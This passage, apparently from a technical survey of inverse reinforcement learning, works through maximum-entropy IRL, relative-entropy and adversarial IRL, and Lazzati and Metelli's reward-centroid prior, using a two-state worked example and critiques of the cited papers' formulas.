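The Lagrangian for causal entropy is the expected return for the reward w·φ, plus the entropy of the actions, minus a constant. For fixed weights, the best policy is therefore the soft-optimal policy described earlier, with an entropy weight of 1:

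Q(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

We again fit the weights by maximum likelihood. By the formulas above, log π(a|s) is the reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, minus V(s). When we sum these terms along the expert's trajectories, weighting step t by γᵗ (starting from t = 0), the values cancel on average except at the starting state s₀. This leaves w·μ_E − V(s₀), whose gradient is μ_E − μ_π, where μ_π holds the expected counts under the current policy.

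Gleave and Toyer point out that when γ is below 1, this is not quite an ordinary likelihood, because the factors of γ give later actions less weight. They also note that the values cancel only approximately in a finite set of recordings, because the transitions do not occur in exactly the expected proportions.

The algorithm is as follows:

1. Set the weights w to zero.
2. Run soft value iteration, which means repeating the equations for Q and V until the values stop changing. Compute π from the result.
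3. Start from the initial state and follow the probabilities forward through π and the transitions to get μ_π.
4. Add α(μ_E − μ_π) to the weights, where α is a small step size.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the counts match.

This hand calculation uses the two-state source with γ = 0.9 and one feature for each state-action pair, so the weights are the four rewards. The expert plays a1 in s1 with probability 0.9 and each action in s2 with probability 0.5. When all the rewards are zero, the soft-optimal policy plays every action with probability 0.5.

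| Discounted count | a1 in s1 | a2 in s1 | a1 in s2 | a2 in s2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 4.74 | 0.53 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| First policy | 0.91 | 0.91 | 4.09 | 4.09 |
| Gradient | 3.83 | −0.38 | −1.72 | −1.72 |

The first step raises the reward for staying in s1 and lowers the other three rewards. In this example, all later gradients lie along the same line, and the algorithm ends at about (0.53, −0.05, −0.24, −0.24).

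Soft value iteration takes most of the time. With S states and A actions, one sweep takes up to S²A operations because it considers every possible next state for each state and action. It takes SA when each action has only one possible result. For a grid world with deterministic moves and a limit of H steps, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues give a running time proportional to SAH in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026). Without a step limit, each sweep multiplies the error by the discount factor γ, so reducing it a hundredfold takes about 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and 460 at γ = 0.99. Following the policy forward takes about as long again.

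The main obstacle is the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state, as Arora and Doshi note. The number of demonstrations hardly matters, because the engineer computes μ_E once.

Snoswell and colleagues found that the published algorithms for the trajectory version, and most code based on them, compute only approximate gradients when transitions are random. Their exact algorithm also accepts recordings of different lengths. Its running time is proportional to the square of the longest recording's length, or to the length itself if the shorter recordings are padded. In their experiments, exact gradients led to better rewards.

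### A distribution over trajectories

In the derivation above, p(τ) assigns probabilities to trajectories. The maximum-entropy method estimates only one weight vector, so it gives no probabilities to rival rewards such as R1 and R2. Arora and Doshi mistakenly introduce entropy methods as a way to obtain a distribution over potential reward functions, although in their own equations the distribution is also over trajectories.

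*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) correctly describes the output as a single stochastic policy that matches the feature counts. Arora and Doshi also describe a variant that puts the distribution over deterministic policies. With A actions and S states there are A^S of these, so the two-state example has only four, however long the recordings are. This variant doesn't average over rewards either.

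The distinction matters for transfer. The posterior mean reward has the lowest expected regret because the engineer has weighted and averaged the candidate rewards, but a maximum-entropy reward lacks this property. Its policy is random because the constraints leave some of the expert's behaviour undetermined, not because it is a compromise between candidate rewards.

To get a distribution over rewards, an engineer can put a prior on the weights and use the soft-optimal policy as the likelihood, which is Bayesian IRL with a different behaviour model.

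The randomness can also be interpreted in more than one way. Osa and colleagues point out that economists, notably John Rust, derived the same form of policy by assuming that people act optimally but respond to random influences the observer cannot see. Under this interpretation, an expert who plays a2 in s1 one time in ten has a good reason each time, whereas Gleave and Toyer treat such deviations as mistakes. The demonstrations are equally probable under both interpretations.

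### What the entropy rule guarantees

The usual justification for maximising entropy comes from a forecasting game. A forecaster assigns a probability to every trajectory. An adversary then chooses how the expert really behaves, subject only to the known feature counts. The forecaster's loss is −log p(τ), where τ is the trajectory that occurs, so the loss is large when the forecaster gave that trajectory a low probability.

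With the maximum-entropy forecast, the average loss is log Z(w) − w·μ_E. This depends on the expert's behaviour only through the counts, so the adversary cannot increase it. Against any other forecast, the adversary can make the expert follow the maximum-entropy distribution. The average loss is then higher, because average log loss is lowest when the forecast matches the expert's distribution. The maximum-entropy forecast therefore has the smallest worst-case loss.

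Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid proved a general version of this result in 2004. Ziebart extended it in his 2010 thesis to causal entropy, where the forecaster predicts each action from what has happened so far. The causal proof is almost the same, with V(s₀) in place of log Z(w).

If the features don't indicate which action the expert plays in s2, the maximum-entropy forecast gives each action a probability of 0.5, and its loss is 0.69 per step whatever the expert does. A forecaster who gives a1 a probability of 0.9 loses 0.11 per step if the expert always plays a1, but 2.30 if the expert always plays a2.

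This minimax guarantee is about predicting the expert in the source. The game doesn't include the target's transitions or regret. The separate guarantee about return, which comes from matching the counts, doesn't carry over to the target either. The expert's discounted count for a1 in s1 is 4.74 in the source, but no policy can match that in the target, where playing a1 in s1 moves the agent to s2 permanently and the count can't exceed 1. The engineer has to plan on the fitted reward instead, so the result depends on which reward the algorithm selected.

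### Does it resolve the ambiguity?

Shah and colleagues say that maximum-entropy IRL was introduced to resolve the ambiguity of IRL. Osa and colleagues say researchers use the principle to obtain the unique reward function, and Snoswell and colleagues say their version leads to a unique set of reward parameters. The principle does determine a unique source policy, but the reward is unique only if the features are restrictive enough.

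With one feature for each state-action pair, only the expert's own policy matches the counts at the states the expert visits, so maximizing entropy doesn't affect the choice there. Every reward in the soft-optimal feasible set, which consists of log π plus any shaping term, produces the expert's policy and so has the same likelihood. The likelihood is therefore flat in S directions, and the data don't determine where along them the algorithm should stop.

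Gradient ascent does stop at a particular reward, for a reason that has nothing to do with entropy. Under any policy, the discounted visits to a state equal the probability p₀(s) of starting there plus the discounted visits that arrive from elsewhere:

Σ μ(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ p(s|s′, a′) μ(s′, a′),

where the first sum is over actions and the second is over all pairs s′, a′. This holds for both the expert and the learner. Subtracting one equation from the other removes p₀. Writing δ = μ_E − μ_π for the gradient, multiplying by an arbitrary V(s) and summing over states gives

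Σ δ(s, a) [V(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′)] = 0.

The expression in brackets is a shaping term, so every gradient is orthogonal to every shaping direction. If the algorithm starts from zero, it never adds shaping to the reward. It therefore ends at the point of the feasible set closest to zero, which is the reward with the smallest sum of squared entries.

The hand calculation gives the same result. Setting V(s1) = 1 and V(s2) = 0 gives the shaping term (0.1, 1, 0, 0). Its dot product with the gradient (3.83, −0.38, −1.72, −1.72) is 0.38 − 0.38 = 0.

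As the source's discount factor tends to 1, the shaping directions let us change r12 on its own or add a constant to the other three entries. The selected reward has the smallest norm, so r12 = 0 and the other entries add up to zero. We get those entries by taking log 0.9, log 0.5 and log 0.5 and subtracting their average from each, which makes the reward about (0.39, 0, −0.20, −0.20).

The reward for leaving s1, r12, can take any value. A soft-optimal expert with this reward will leave eventually, and if it hardly discounts the future, a one-off reward counts the same whenever it comes, so r12 does not affect how soon the expert leaves. In the target, however, a2 keeps the agent in s1, so the agent earns r12 at every step it stays.

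With a discount factor of 0.9 in the target, the scaled return under the selected reward is 0 for staying and −0.14 for going, so staying is optimal under ordinary planning. But that result depends on r12 being zero, and the algorithm left r12 at zero only because r12 started there. If the engineer had started r12 at −1, it would have ended at −1. That reward fits the expert equally well, and under it the agent should go, because staying has a regret of 0.86.

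| Features and starting point | Selected reward | Ordinary planning | Chance of going at each step, soft planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four features, all from 0 | (0.39, 0, −0.20, −0.20) | Stay | 0.43 |
| Four features, r12 from −1 | (0.39, −1, −0.20, −0.20) | Go | 0.78 |
| One feature, being in s1 | (0.59, 0.59, 0, 0) | Stay | 0.22 |

In the last row, the weights are unique. In general, this happens when no weighted sum of the features is a shaping term unless all the weights are zero. But here the uniqueness comes from the choice of features, which amounts to the earlier assumption that the reward depends only on the state.

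The smallest-norm result also assumes plain gradient ascent. Adjusting the step size separately for each weight, or measuring a feature in different units, can lead to a different reward with the same likelihood. Arora and Doshi report that the original method used exponentiated gradient descent, which multiplies the weights instead of adding to them, so the derivation above does not apply to it.

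The table also shows that ordinary and soft planning can produce different policies. In the first row, a soft-planning agent has a 43% chance of going at each step, so it has only a 6% chance of still being in s1 after five steps. It tends to move to s2 because of the entropy bonus. Both actions in s2 have the same reward, so the agent can choose between them at random and collect a bonus of 0.69 at every step, whereas acting at random in s1 would soon take it out of that state.

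If the engineer wants to predict how the expert would behave in the target, soft planning is the consistent choice. If the aim is a high return and the expert's deviations were mistakes, ordinary planning is better because it doesn't copy them. For soft planning, the engineer must also keep the fitted reward at its original scale, since rescaling changes the soft-optimal policy.

### Predicting taxi routes

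The first large test of maximum-entropy IRL was a prediction task, the kind of task the log-loss argument covers. Ziebart and colleagues (2008) used GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who drove more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. They modelled the road network as a deterministic MDP with over 300,000 road segments as states. The features described the turns between roads and properties of the roads such as type, speed and number of lanes.

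The researchers gave each method the start and destination of trips it had not seen and compared the predicted routes with the real ones. The first baseline was the fastest route. The second was maximum margin planning, which looks for weights that make the demonstrated route better than the alternatives by a clear margin. The third was a model in which the driver chooses each turn with a probability that depends on the turn's Q-value, much like the Boltzmann experts above.

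| Method | Distance in common with the real route | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | n/a |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | n/a |
| Boltzmann choice at each turn | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy was best on every measure, but it beat the Boltzmann model by only 1.5 percentage points on shared distance. The difference in log-probability is more impressive, because maximum entropy made the real routes about 2.9 times as probable as the Boltzmann model did (geometric mean over trips).

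The weights worked for new combinations of start and destination, so the method generalised to some extent. But the test trips were on the same road network, and the prediction scores do not measure how much return a taxi would lose by following the learned reward in another city.

### Relative entropy and learning without a model

The algorithm above needs the transition probabilities. In 2011, Boularias, Kober and Peters introduced a variant called relative-entropy IRL, which does not need them. The engineer chooses a baseline policy and looks for the distribution over trajectories that is closest to the baseline's in KL divergence, while matching the expert's counts to within a set tolerance. The solution is

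p(τ) ∝ p_b(τ) exp(w·φ(τ)),

where p_b(τ) is the probability of τ under the baseline policy and the environment's transitions. Snoswell and colleagues show that this is the original maximum-entropy model with a different reference distribution. If all trajectories have the same length, the two models coincide when the baseline picks actions uniformly at random.

To estimate the gradient by importance sampling, the engineer runs the baseline policy in the real environment or a simulator and weights each recorded trajectory by exp(w·φ(τ)). The unknown transition probabilities cancel because they appear in both p and p_b. The expert doesn't have to be optimal. Osa and colleagues describe a robot that learned ball-in-a-cup with this method.

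However, the learned reward now describes only how the expert differs from the baseline, so the engineer can't interpret it without knowing the baseline. If the baseline is the expert's own policy, it already matches the counts, and the best weights are all zero. That result is correct within the method, but planning with a zero reward in the target would make every policy optimal.

Importance sampling also works badly when the baseline rarely produces behaviour like the expert's, since a few trajectories then have nearly all the weight. Guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in 2016, deals with this by training the sampling policy on the current reward as the reward improves. The policy needs only a few training steps after each reward update, because the importance weights correct for the remaining difference. The method also replaces the weighted features with a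 neural network. Gleave and Toyer note that the original justification by feature matching no longer applies when the reward is non-linear, although using such a reward seems to work well in practice.

### Transfer to a new environment

Adversarial IRL (AIRL), from a 2018 paper by Fu, Luo and Levine, was designed to learn rewards that transfer to new environments. It trains a policy to imitate the expert and a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the policy's actions from the expert's. At the optimum, the discriminator's score for an action is log π(a|s), which on its own is a poor reward for a new environment. AIRL therefore splits the score into a state-only reward g(s) and a shaping term with its own network.

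Gleave and Toyer prove that g(s) equals the true reward up to an added constant if the true reward depends only on the state, the transitions are deterministic, training reaches the global optimum, and chains of links connect every pair of states. Two states are directly linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state.

The two-state source meets the last condition, because from s1 the agent can reach both s1 and s2. A grid world where every move leads to a neighbouring cell fails it. If we colour the cells like a chessboard, every move takes the agent to a cell of the other colour, so no chain of links connects a black cell to a white one. Adding an action that keeps the agent in place fixes this. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether the standard robot-simulation and Atari benchmarks meet the condition.

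Fu and colleagues tested transfer in simulation by moving the wall in a maze and by disabling two legs of a four-legged robot. Agents retrained on the state-only reward adapted, whereas rewards that also depended on the action did not transfer well. This supports the theory, but Fu and colleagues had chosen tasks whose true reward depended mainly on the state. Restricting the reward to depend only on the state would exclude the true reward of an expert who dislikes an action for its own sake, like the one with reward R1.

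A high score in the source environment is weak evidence that a method has learned a useful reward. Gleave and Toyer discuss Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose trial ends when it falls over. An agent can perform quite well in Hopper with a constant positive reward for every step before the end, even though that reward contains no information from the expert. Some implementations build in such a reward by accident because their network can output only positive numbers. Gleave and Toyer recommend comparing methods on trials of fixed length.

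The ambiguity of IRL takes another form in recent work on learning constraints. Shah and colleagues assume that several experts have different preferences but must all avoid the same forbidden states. Their method, MOCI, groups the demonstrations by preference, fits a maximum-entropy reward to each group, and then adds forbidden states one at a time if doing so makes the demonstrations more probable. In a test on a 6 × 6 grid with 20 demonstrations, it correctly marked the water cells as forbidden, but it also marked some ordinary cells that neither type of expert had visited.

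These false alarms occur because forbidding a state that no expert visited removes trajectories from Z(w) without removing any demonstration, which raises the likelihood of every demonstration. MOCI stops when the gain falls below a threshold, which limits the number of errors but doesn't distinguish a forbidden state from an unpopular one. In the two-state example, an expert who never left s1 would make s2 look forbidden. An agent in the target would then stay in s1 even if the true reward were R1, with a regret of 1.82.

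## Averaging with the centroid of the feasible set

The posterior mean depends on a prior, and an engineer with no beliefs about the reward still has to pick one. Lazzati and Metelli (AISTATS 2026) choose one that gives the mean a simple formula. They take a bounded part of the feasible set, weight every reward in it equally, and plan with its centre of mass, the reward centroid. By the linearity proof above, the resulting policy has the lowest expected regret under those weights. Computing the centroid requires neither sampling nor knowledge of the source's transition probabilities.

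The result depends on which bounded part of the feasible set the engineer takes. In the two-state example, their choice and the more familiar hypercube lead to opposite policies.

### The bias of the hypercube prior

The hypercube prior treats all rewards with entries between −1 and +1 as equally plausible. Lazzati and Metelli object that this gives some policies more weight than others. The two-state source has four deterministic policies, and as the discount factor tends to 1, each is optimal for a different share of the hypercube.

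| Action in s1 | Action in s2 | Condition on the reward | Share of the hypercube |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 (stay) | a1 | r11 ≥ r21 ≥ r22 | 1/6 |
| a1 (stay) | a2 | r11 ≥ r22 ≥ r21 | 1/6 |
| a2 (leave) | a1 | r21 is the largest of the three | 1/3 |
| a2 (leave) | a2 | r22 is the largest of the three | 1/3 |

Their proof works out the first row. The hypercube has a volume of 2⁴ = 16, and the reward functions that make a1 optimal in both states have a volume of 8/3, which is one sixth of the total instead of one quarter. The prior favours leaving because an agent in s2 can choose between two rewards, while an agent that stays in s1 can only collect r11. If s2 had ten actions, staying would be optimal for one in eleven reward functions.

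Noisy experts have the same problem. In a single state with two actions and a soft-optimal expert with λ = 1, the expert's policy fixes the difference between the two rewards, so the feasible set is a diagonal line across the square of possible rewards. If the expert picks each action half the time, the line runs from corner to corner, and r(s, a2) can take any value in a range of length 2. If the expert picks a1 one time in three, the line is off-centre and the range shrinks to 2 − log 2, or about 1.31.

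Whether this is a fault is debatable. An expert whose tastes were random would leave s1 two times out of three, so the hypercube prior correctly reflects what the engineer knows about the source. Lazzati and Metelli reply that the prior then encodes knowledge about the expert that the engineer doesn't have. They also prove that, for optimal experts, the bias disappears on average if the transition probabilities are drawn uniformly at random, because every environment that favours one policy over another has a mirror image, with the actions relabelled, that favours the other. The bias therefore comes from the structure of the particular environment. For the two noisy models, it can remain even after averaging over environments.

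### Limiting values and advantages

Their alternative is to limit the values and advantages that a reward produces, rather than limiting the reward directly. By the earlier formula, every reward that makes a policy π optimal is a shaping term plus an advantage, which is zero for the action that π takes and at most zero for the others. If each V(s) in the shaping term can range from −c to c, and each free advantage from −C₂ to 0, the allowed values and advantages form a box. The formula is linear, so it maps this box to a slanted box of rewards and multiplies the volume by |det(I − γP)|, where P holds the probabilities of moving from state to state under π.

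In the two-state source with γ = 0.9, this factor is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for a policy that stays and 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 for a policy that leaves. With the same limits for every policy, the leaving policies would have ten times the volume of the staying ones. Lazzati and Metelli cancel the factor by making the limit on values depend on the policy:

|V(s)| ≤ C₁k, where k = |det(I − γP)|^(−1/S).

In the example, k is 10 for staying and about 3.16 for leaving. With S states and A actions, the volume for any deterministic policy is now

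|det(I − γP)| × (2C₁k)^S × C₂^(S(A−1)) = (2C₁)^S × C₂^(S(A−1)).

The right-hand side doesn't contain π. In the two-state example it is 4C₁²C₂² for all four policies, so each gets one quarter. This is what Lazzati and Metelli mean by an unbiased prior.

The noisy models are simpler because a policy's feasible set is a fixed term plus every possible shaping term. If the limits on V are the same for all policies, the sets for two policies differ only in position. The limit on advantages must be loose enough to include every policy the expert might have. For the soft-optimal model, this means C₂ ≥ λ log(1/π_min), where π_min is the smallest action probability. The paper gives a weaker condition for Boltzmann experts, β log(1/(Aπ_min)), which can be too small. With two actions, β = 1 and π_min = 0.1, it allows advantages down to −1.6, but an expert who plays the actions with probabilities 0.9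 and 0.1 has an advantage of −2.2. A limit of β log(1/π_min) is safe.

Lazzati and Metelli recommend limits large enough for the new set to contain the hypercube, and they describe the two sets as close in size. In the two-state example, however, the new set is much larger. At γ = 0.9, the recommended C₁ is 19, so each state's value under a staying policy can range from −190 to 190. The reward r11 is then between −19 and 19, but r12 can be anywhere from −381 to 361. (These figures use C₂ = 20. The paper's value of 19 is slightly too small for the set to contain the hypercube, because the reward (1, −1, −1, −1) is in the hypercube and gives leaving an advantage of −20.) The new prior therefore allows for an expert who hates or loves leaving s1 far more than anything else in the environment.

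### Three closed forms

With these limits, each state's value is as likely to be positive as negative, so it averages to zero. The shaping terms therefore vanish, and only the average advantages remain.

Take an optimal expert first. In a visited state, the expert's action has an advantage of zero, and each other action has an average advantage of −C₂/2. In an unvisited state, the engineer doesn't know which action the expert would play. All the possibilities have equal weight, so each of the A actions is the expert's choice in a fraction 1/A of cases and averages −C₂/2 in the rest. Adding C₂/2 to every entry and then dividing by C₂/2 leaves the optimal policy unchanged and gives the optimal expert's centroid:

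- 1 for the action the expert plays in a visited state
- 0 for every other action in a visited state
- 1/A for every action in an unvisited state.

For a noisy expert who visits every state, the feasible set has no free advantages to average. The centroid is the fixed term of the earlier formula, without its scale factor:

- log π(a|s) for a soft-optimal expert
- log [π(a|s) / max π(a′|s)] for a Boltzmann expert.

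None of these formulas contains the limits C₁ and C₂ or the source's transition probabilities, so the prior's centroid does not depend on the source's dynamics, even though the prior itself does.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that if the behaviour model is right, a policy that is optimal for the centroid in the source environment is also optimal there for the expert's true reward. For the noisy models, this holds because the centroid and the true reward differ only by shaping and scale. For an optimal expert, it holds because the expert's policy earns the centroid's maximum of 1 at every step, and no policy that departs from it in the visited states can earn as much.

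The zero averages also mean that the centroid, before rescaling, is the reward function of an expert who values every state equally and cares only about which action to take in each. This matters once the transitions change.

### The two averages in the example

The optimal expert in the two-state source plays a1 in s1 and never visits s2. The centroid is therefore (1, 0, 0.5, 0.5).

For the hypercube, as γ tends to 1, the expert's behaviour shows that r11 is the largest of r11, r21 and r22, each drawn uniformly between −1 and +1. The largest of three such numbers averages 0.5. The three sum to zero on average, so r21 and r22 must average −0.25 each. Nothing restricts r12, so its average is 0. The mean reward over the feasible set is therefore (0.5, 0, −0.25, −0.25).

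In the target, where a1 now leads to s2 and a2 keeps the agent in s1, the two criteria disagree.

| Prior | Mean reward | Staying | Going | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypercube | (0.5, 0, −0.25, −0.25) | 0 | −0.175 | Stay |
| Unbiased | (1, 0, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.55 | Go |

Using a source discount factor of 0.9 instead of the limit changes the hypercube mean only slightly, to (0.52, −0.05, −0.21, −0.21), and the agent should still stay.

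The criteria imply different reasons why the expert stayed. Under the hypercube prior, r12 is too small to matter much when the expert is patient, so the expert must have stayed because s2 is worse than s1. Under the unbiased prior, s2 is equally likely to be more or less valuable than s1, and whenever it is more valuable, r12 is low enough to keep the expert away. The expert's choice to stay is then evidence against the action a2, but not against s2.

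This also makes the unbiased prior's choice less decisive than the gap between 0 and 0.55 suggests. With C₁ = 19 and C₂ = 20, going and then playing a1 in s2 is better than staying under about 51% of the rewards in the bounded feasible set, and staying is better under the rest, often by more than 100 in scaled return.

For a noisy expert, the centroid and maximum-entropy IRL can also lead to different policies. The soft-optimal expert in the previous section played a1 in s1 with probability 0.9 and chose evenly in s2. Gradient ascent from zero selected the reward (0.53, −0.05, −0.24, −0.24), under which ordinary planning keeps the agent in s1. The centroid for the same expert is (−0.11, −2.30, −0.69, −0.69). Under this reward, staying returns −2.30 and going returns −0.63, so the agent should go. Both rewards fit the expert perfectly and differ only by shaping.

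### Counting actions

The algorithms need only a fixed set of recordings. For an optimal expert, the engineer lists the visited states and the action played in each, then fills in 1, 0 and 1/A. For a noisy expert, the engineer does the following:

1. For each state, count the recordings that visit it, and note the action the expert played on the first visit.
2. Divide to get the frequency of each action.
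3. Raise any frequency below a chosen floor to that floor, to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.
4. Take the logarithm and, for a Boltzmann expert, subtract the largest logarithm in the state.

Counting only first visits keeps the observations independent, which simplifies the proofs. Lazzati and Metelli count every visit in practice.

For an optimal expert, the estimate is exactly right as soon as the recordings contain every state that the expert can reach. Let p be the probability that one recording visits the hardest of these states to reach, and let δ be the acceptable chance of failure. The number of recordings that suffices is

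N ≥ log(number of reachable states / δ) / p.

With 20 states, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this is log(400)/0.05, or about 120 recordings. Each recording must have at least as many steps as there are states, here 20, so that it can reach every state. Longer recordings make p larger but take more steps to collect.

A noisy expert needs far more data because the engineer has to estimate probabilities. For a soft-optimal expert, the paper's bound for getting every entry of the centroid within ε is

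N ≥ 16 log²(4SA/δ) / (p × ε² × floor).

With the same 20 states, 5 actions, ε = 0.1 and a floor of 0.05, this is about 52 million recordings. The corresponding bound for a Boltzmann expert is about 124 million.

The printed bound for the soft-optimal case doesn't follow from the proof. Taking the logarithm can multiply an error in a probability by up to 1/floor, so the probabilities must be accurate to within ε × floor. The number of recordings needed grows with the inverse square of that accuracy, so the floor should be squared in the bound, which raises the number required to about a billion.

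In practice, the requirement is probably much lower. By the usual standard-error formula for a frequency, estimating the logarithm of a 5% probability to within 0.1, with enough confidence for all 100 entries at once, takes about 23,000 visits to each state. If one recording in 20 reaches the rarest state, that is about 460,000 recordings. Engineers will rarely have this many either, but they may not need such accuracy. If every entry is within ε of the true centroid, planning on the estimate loses at most 2ε of scaled return, as measured by the true centroid. In the noisy two-state example, going beats staying by 1.67, so an error of 0.8 could not change the choice. Accepting an error of 0.8 instead of 0.1 reduces the bound on the number of recordings 64-fold.

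The algorithms also differ in how they treat unvisited states. If the expert is optimal, unvisited states get a reward of 1/A, which is higher than the reward of an action the expert rejected. If the expert is noisy, they get the logarithm of the floor, which is the lowest possible reward and is about −14 with the floor of 10⁻⁶ that Lazzati and Metelli use in their simulations. The formulas for noisy experts assume that the expert visits every state, so this penalty is a convention that the averaging argument does not support. It strongly affects behaviour because an agent that starts in an unvisited state will move quickly to the visited ones.

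### Replaying the expert on a grid

Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the method on the ten-by-ten grid with reversed arrows mentioned earlier, where a fifth action keeps the agent in place. They vary the starting cell and the discount factor, and in some runs they forbid certain cells. They assume the engineer knows the expert's policy exactly in the cells the expert visits, so the simulations have no sampling error. Each simulation took a few seconds on a laptop.

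The centroid's policy is quite similar to a matching policy, whose discounted shares of time on each state-action pair in the target are as close as possible to the expert's shares in the source. Where possible, both repeat the expert's actions in the cells where the expert performed them. The main difference is that the matching policy gives more weight to cells where the expert spent more time, while the centroid treats all visited cells alike. From a starting cell outside the expert's area, the matching policy therefore heads for the most visited cells, while the centroid policy heads for any visited cell. When forbidden cells block the way to part of the expert's area, the matching policy goes around them even at a discount factor of 0.9, while the soft-optimal centroid policy does so only at 0.99.

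For a smaller example of what replaying can involve, suppose the expert walks along a row of cells, playing "right" in cells 1, 2 and 3 and then stopping in cell 4. The centroid gives a reward of 1 for each of these actions, 0 for any other action in those cells, and 0.2 for any action in other cells. In the target, "right" moves the agent left and "left" moves it right. The agent starts in cell 1 and has two main options. It can play "left" three times for no reward to reach cell 4, then stop there and collect 1 per step forever. Or it can play "right" in cell 1, which moves it out of the row to a cell the expert never visited, then step back into cell 1 and repeat.

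| Discount factor in the target | Walk to cell 4 and stop | Shuttle in and out of cell 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.61 |

A patient agent ends up where the expert did, but an impatient one moves back and forth so it can keep playing "right" in cell 1. Moving back and forth would make sense if the expert liked the action itself, but not if the expert played "right" to get to cell 4.

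Lazzati and Metelli also try two simpler approaches. Copying the expert directly, with random actions in unvisited cells, produces rather meaningless behaviour in the target and may break the constraints. Planning on an arbitrary reward from the feasible set produces a policy with little connection to the expert's. The second comparison is weaker than it looks, because the range they give for sampling the advantages includes positive numbers, and a reward with a positive advantage doesn't fit the expert.

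None of the simulations specifies a true reward, so they can't measure regret. They show only that the centroid policy resembles the expert, not that it does what the expert would want. The paper also doesn't compare its method directly with Bayesian samplers such as PolicyWalk or ValueWalk. Lazzati and Metelli say that a test using rewards drawn from their own prior would be unfair, because the samplers need an extra approximation and are therefore necessarily slower and less accurate. That is true if both methods estimate the same centroid, but it doesn't establish whether the unbiased prior leads to lower regret than other priors when the expert's reward comes from a different distribution. An experimenter could test this by drawing true rewards from several distributions, simulating an expert for each, and comparing the return that each method loses in the target.

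### What equal volume does not decide

The unbiased prior gives policies equal volume so that none has an advantage before the demonstrations arrive. Once the engineer knows what the expert does in the visited states, the volume belonging to other behaviour there no longer matters. The mean then depends on how the prior spreads weight among the rewards that fit, which equal volume across policies does not determine.

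For example, the engineer could keep the hypercube and give more weight to the rewards for which staying is optimal. Multiplying their weight by 3/2, and the weight of the others by 3/4, gives each of the four policies a probability of one quarter. But the weight of every reward that fits the expert is multiplied by the same factor, so the mean is still (0.5, 0, −0.25, −0.25) and the agent should still stay. This prior is no longer uniform, but it favours no policy in the source, and it leads to the opposite choice.

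Even within Lazzati and Metelli's construction, the answer depends on centring the values at zero. Moving the whole range for one state's value up or down doesn't change any volume, but it does move the centroid. With C₂ = 20, the centroid before rescaling is (0, −10, −5, −5). If we lower the range for V(s2) by 6, so that under a staying policy it runs from −196 to 184 instead of from −190 to 190, all four policies still have equal volume, but the centroid becomes (0, −4.6, −5.6, −5.6). In the target, staying now returns −4.6 and going returns −5.04, so the agent should stay. A shift of about 3% of the distance from zero to the limit therefore reverses the choice. The equal-volume argument doesn't require centring at zero, though zero is a natural centre for an engineer who doesn't know which states the expert prefers.

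Lazzati and Metelli also consider unequal weights on policies, which might express an engineer's belief that the expert would probably play a1 in s2, for instance. They show that such weights leave the centroid unchanged in visited states. In an unvisited state, the reward for an action becomes the probability that the expert would play it there. (The printed formula sums over the policies that do not play the action, but it should sum over those that do.) In the two-state example, one of the two actions in s2 always has a probability of at least 0.5, so going always returns at least 0.55. Beliefs about what the expert would do in s2 can't make the agent stay, because they contain no information about how good it is to be in s2.

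Giving each policy's feasible set equal volume also does less to equalise probabilities when the expert is noisy. A deterministic expert has a finite number of possible policies, so equal volumes give them equal probabilities. But a noisy expert's action probabilities vary continuously, and the total probability of a range of policies depends on how closely their feasible sets are packed together. With one state and two actions, a reward drawn from the unbiased soft-optimal prior is about 6.6 times as likely to produce an expert who plays a1 between 90% and 99% of the time as one who plays it between 45% and 54% of the time. The prior therefore strongly favours experts with clear preferences, even though each policy's feasible set has the same length. A prior that is uniform over action probabilities would give different proportions, and the demonstrations cannot show which prior is right.

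Lazzati and Metelli also prove that their prior can be biased in the target even though it is unbiased in the source. In their proof, both actions in s1 keep the agent there in the source, but one of them leads to a second state in the target. With C₁ = C₂ = 1 and a discount factor close to 1, staying is optimal in the target for about 40% of the prior's volume and leaving for about 60%. The engineer could remove this bias by building the prior from the target's transitions, but the prior would then generally be biased in the source.

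The other result concerns rewards that depend only on the state. Suppose there are two states, and in each the agent can either stay or switch. Always switching is optimal only if the two states have exactly the same reward, so the rewards that make it optimal have zero volume in the hypercube. Lazzati and Metelli present this as further evidence of the hypercube's bias. But these rewards would have zero volume in any other bounded set too, so an engineer who believes the reward depends only on the state can't have a uniform prior that treats all policies equally.

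Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that it may seem odd for a prior to change with the environment and the behaviour model. They respond that they do not assume the expert's reward was drawn from this prior, but use it as a mathematical tool to find a policy that is less optimistic than one based on an arbitrary reward and less cautious than one that guards against the worst reward. This is reasonable, but it weakens the claim to minimise expected regret. The centroid policy has the lowest average regret under a particular set of weights, and if those weights do not represent anyone's beliefs, the engineer needs another reason to care about that average.

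### Log-policy rewards under new dynamics

The soft-optimal centroid, log π, was already known as a reward. Lazzati and Metelli note that Fu, Luo and Levine had described it as promising for imitation but had shown that it could lead to errors in new environments. For this reason, Fu, Luo and Levine's method, adversarial IRL, uses a state-only reward.

The errors arise because an agent that uses soft planning with the reward log π and λ = 1 copies the expert's action probabilities in a new environment, even if every action now has a different effect. If the value of every state is zero, then Q(s, a) = log π(a|s), and V(s) = log Σ π(a|s) = log 1 = 0, as assumed. The soft-optimal policy is therefore π itself, whatever the transitions are.

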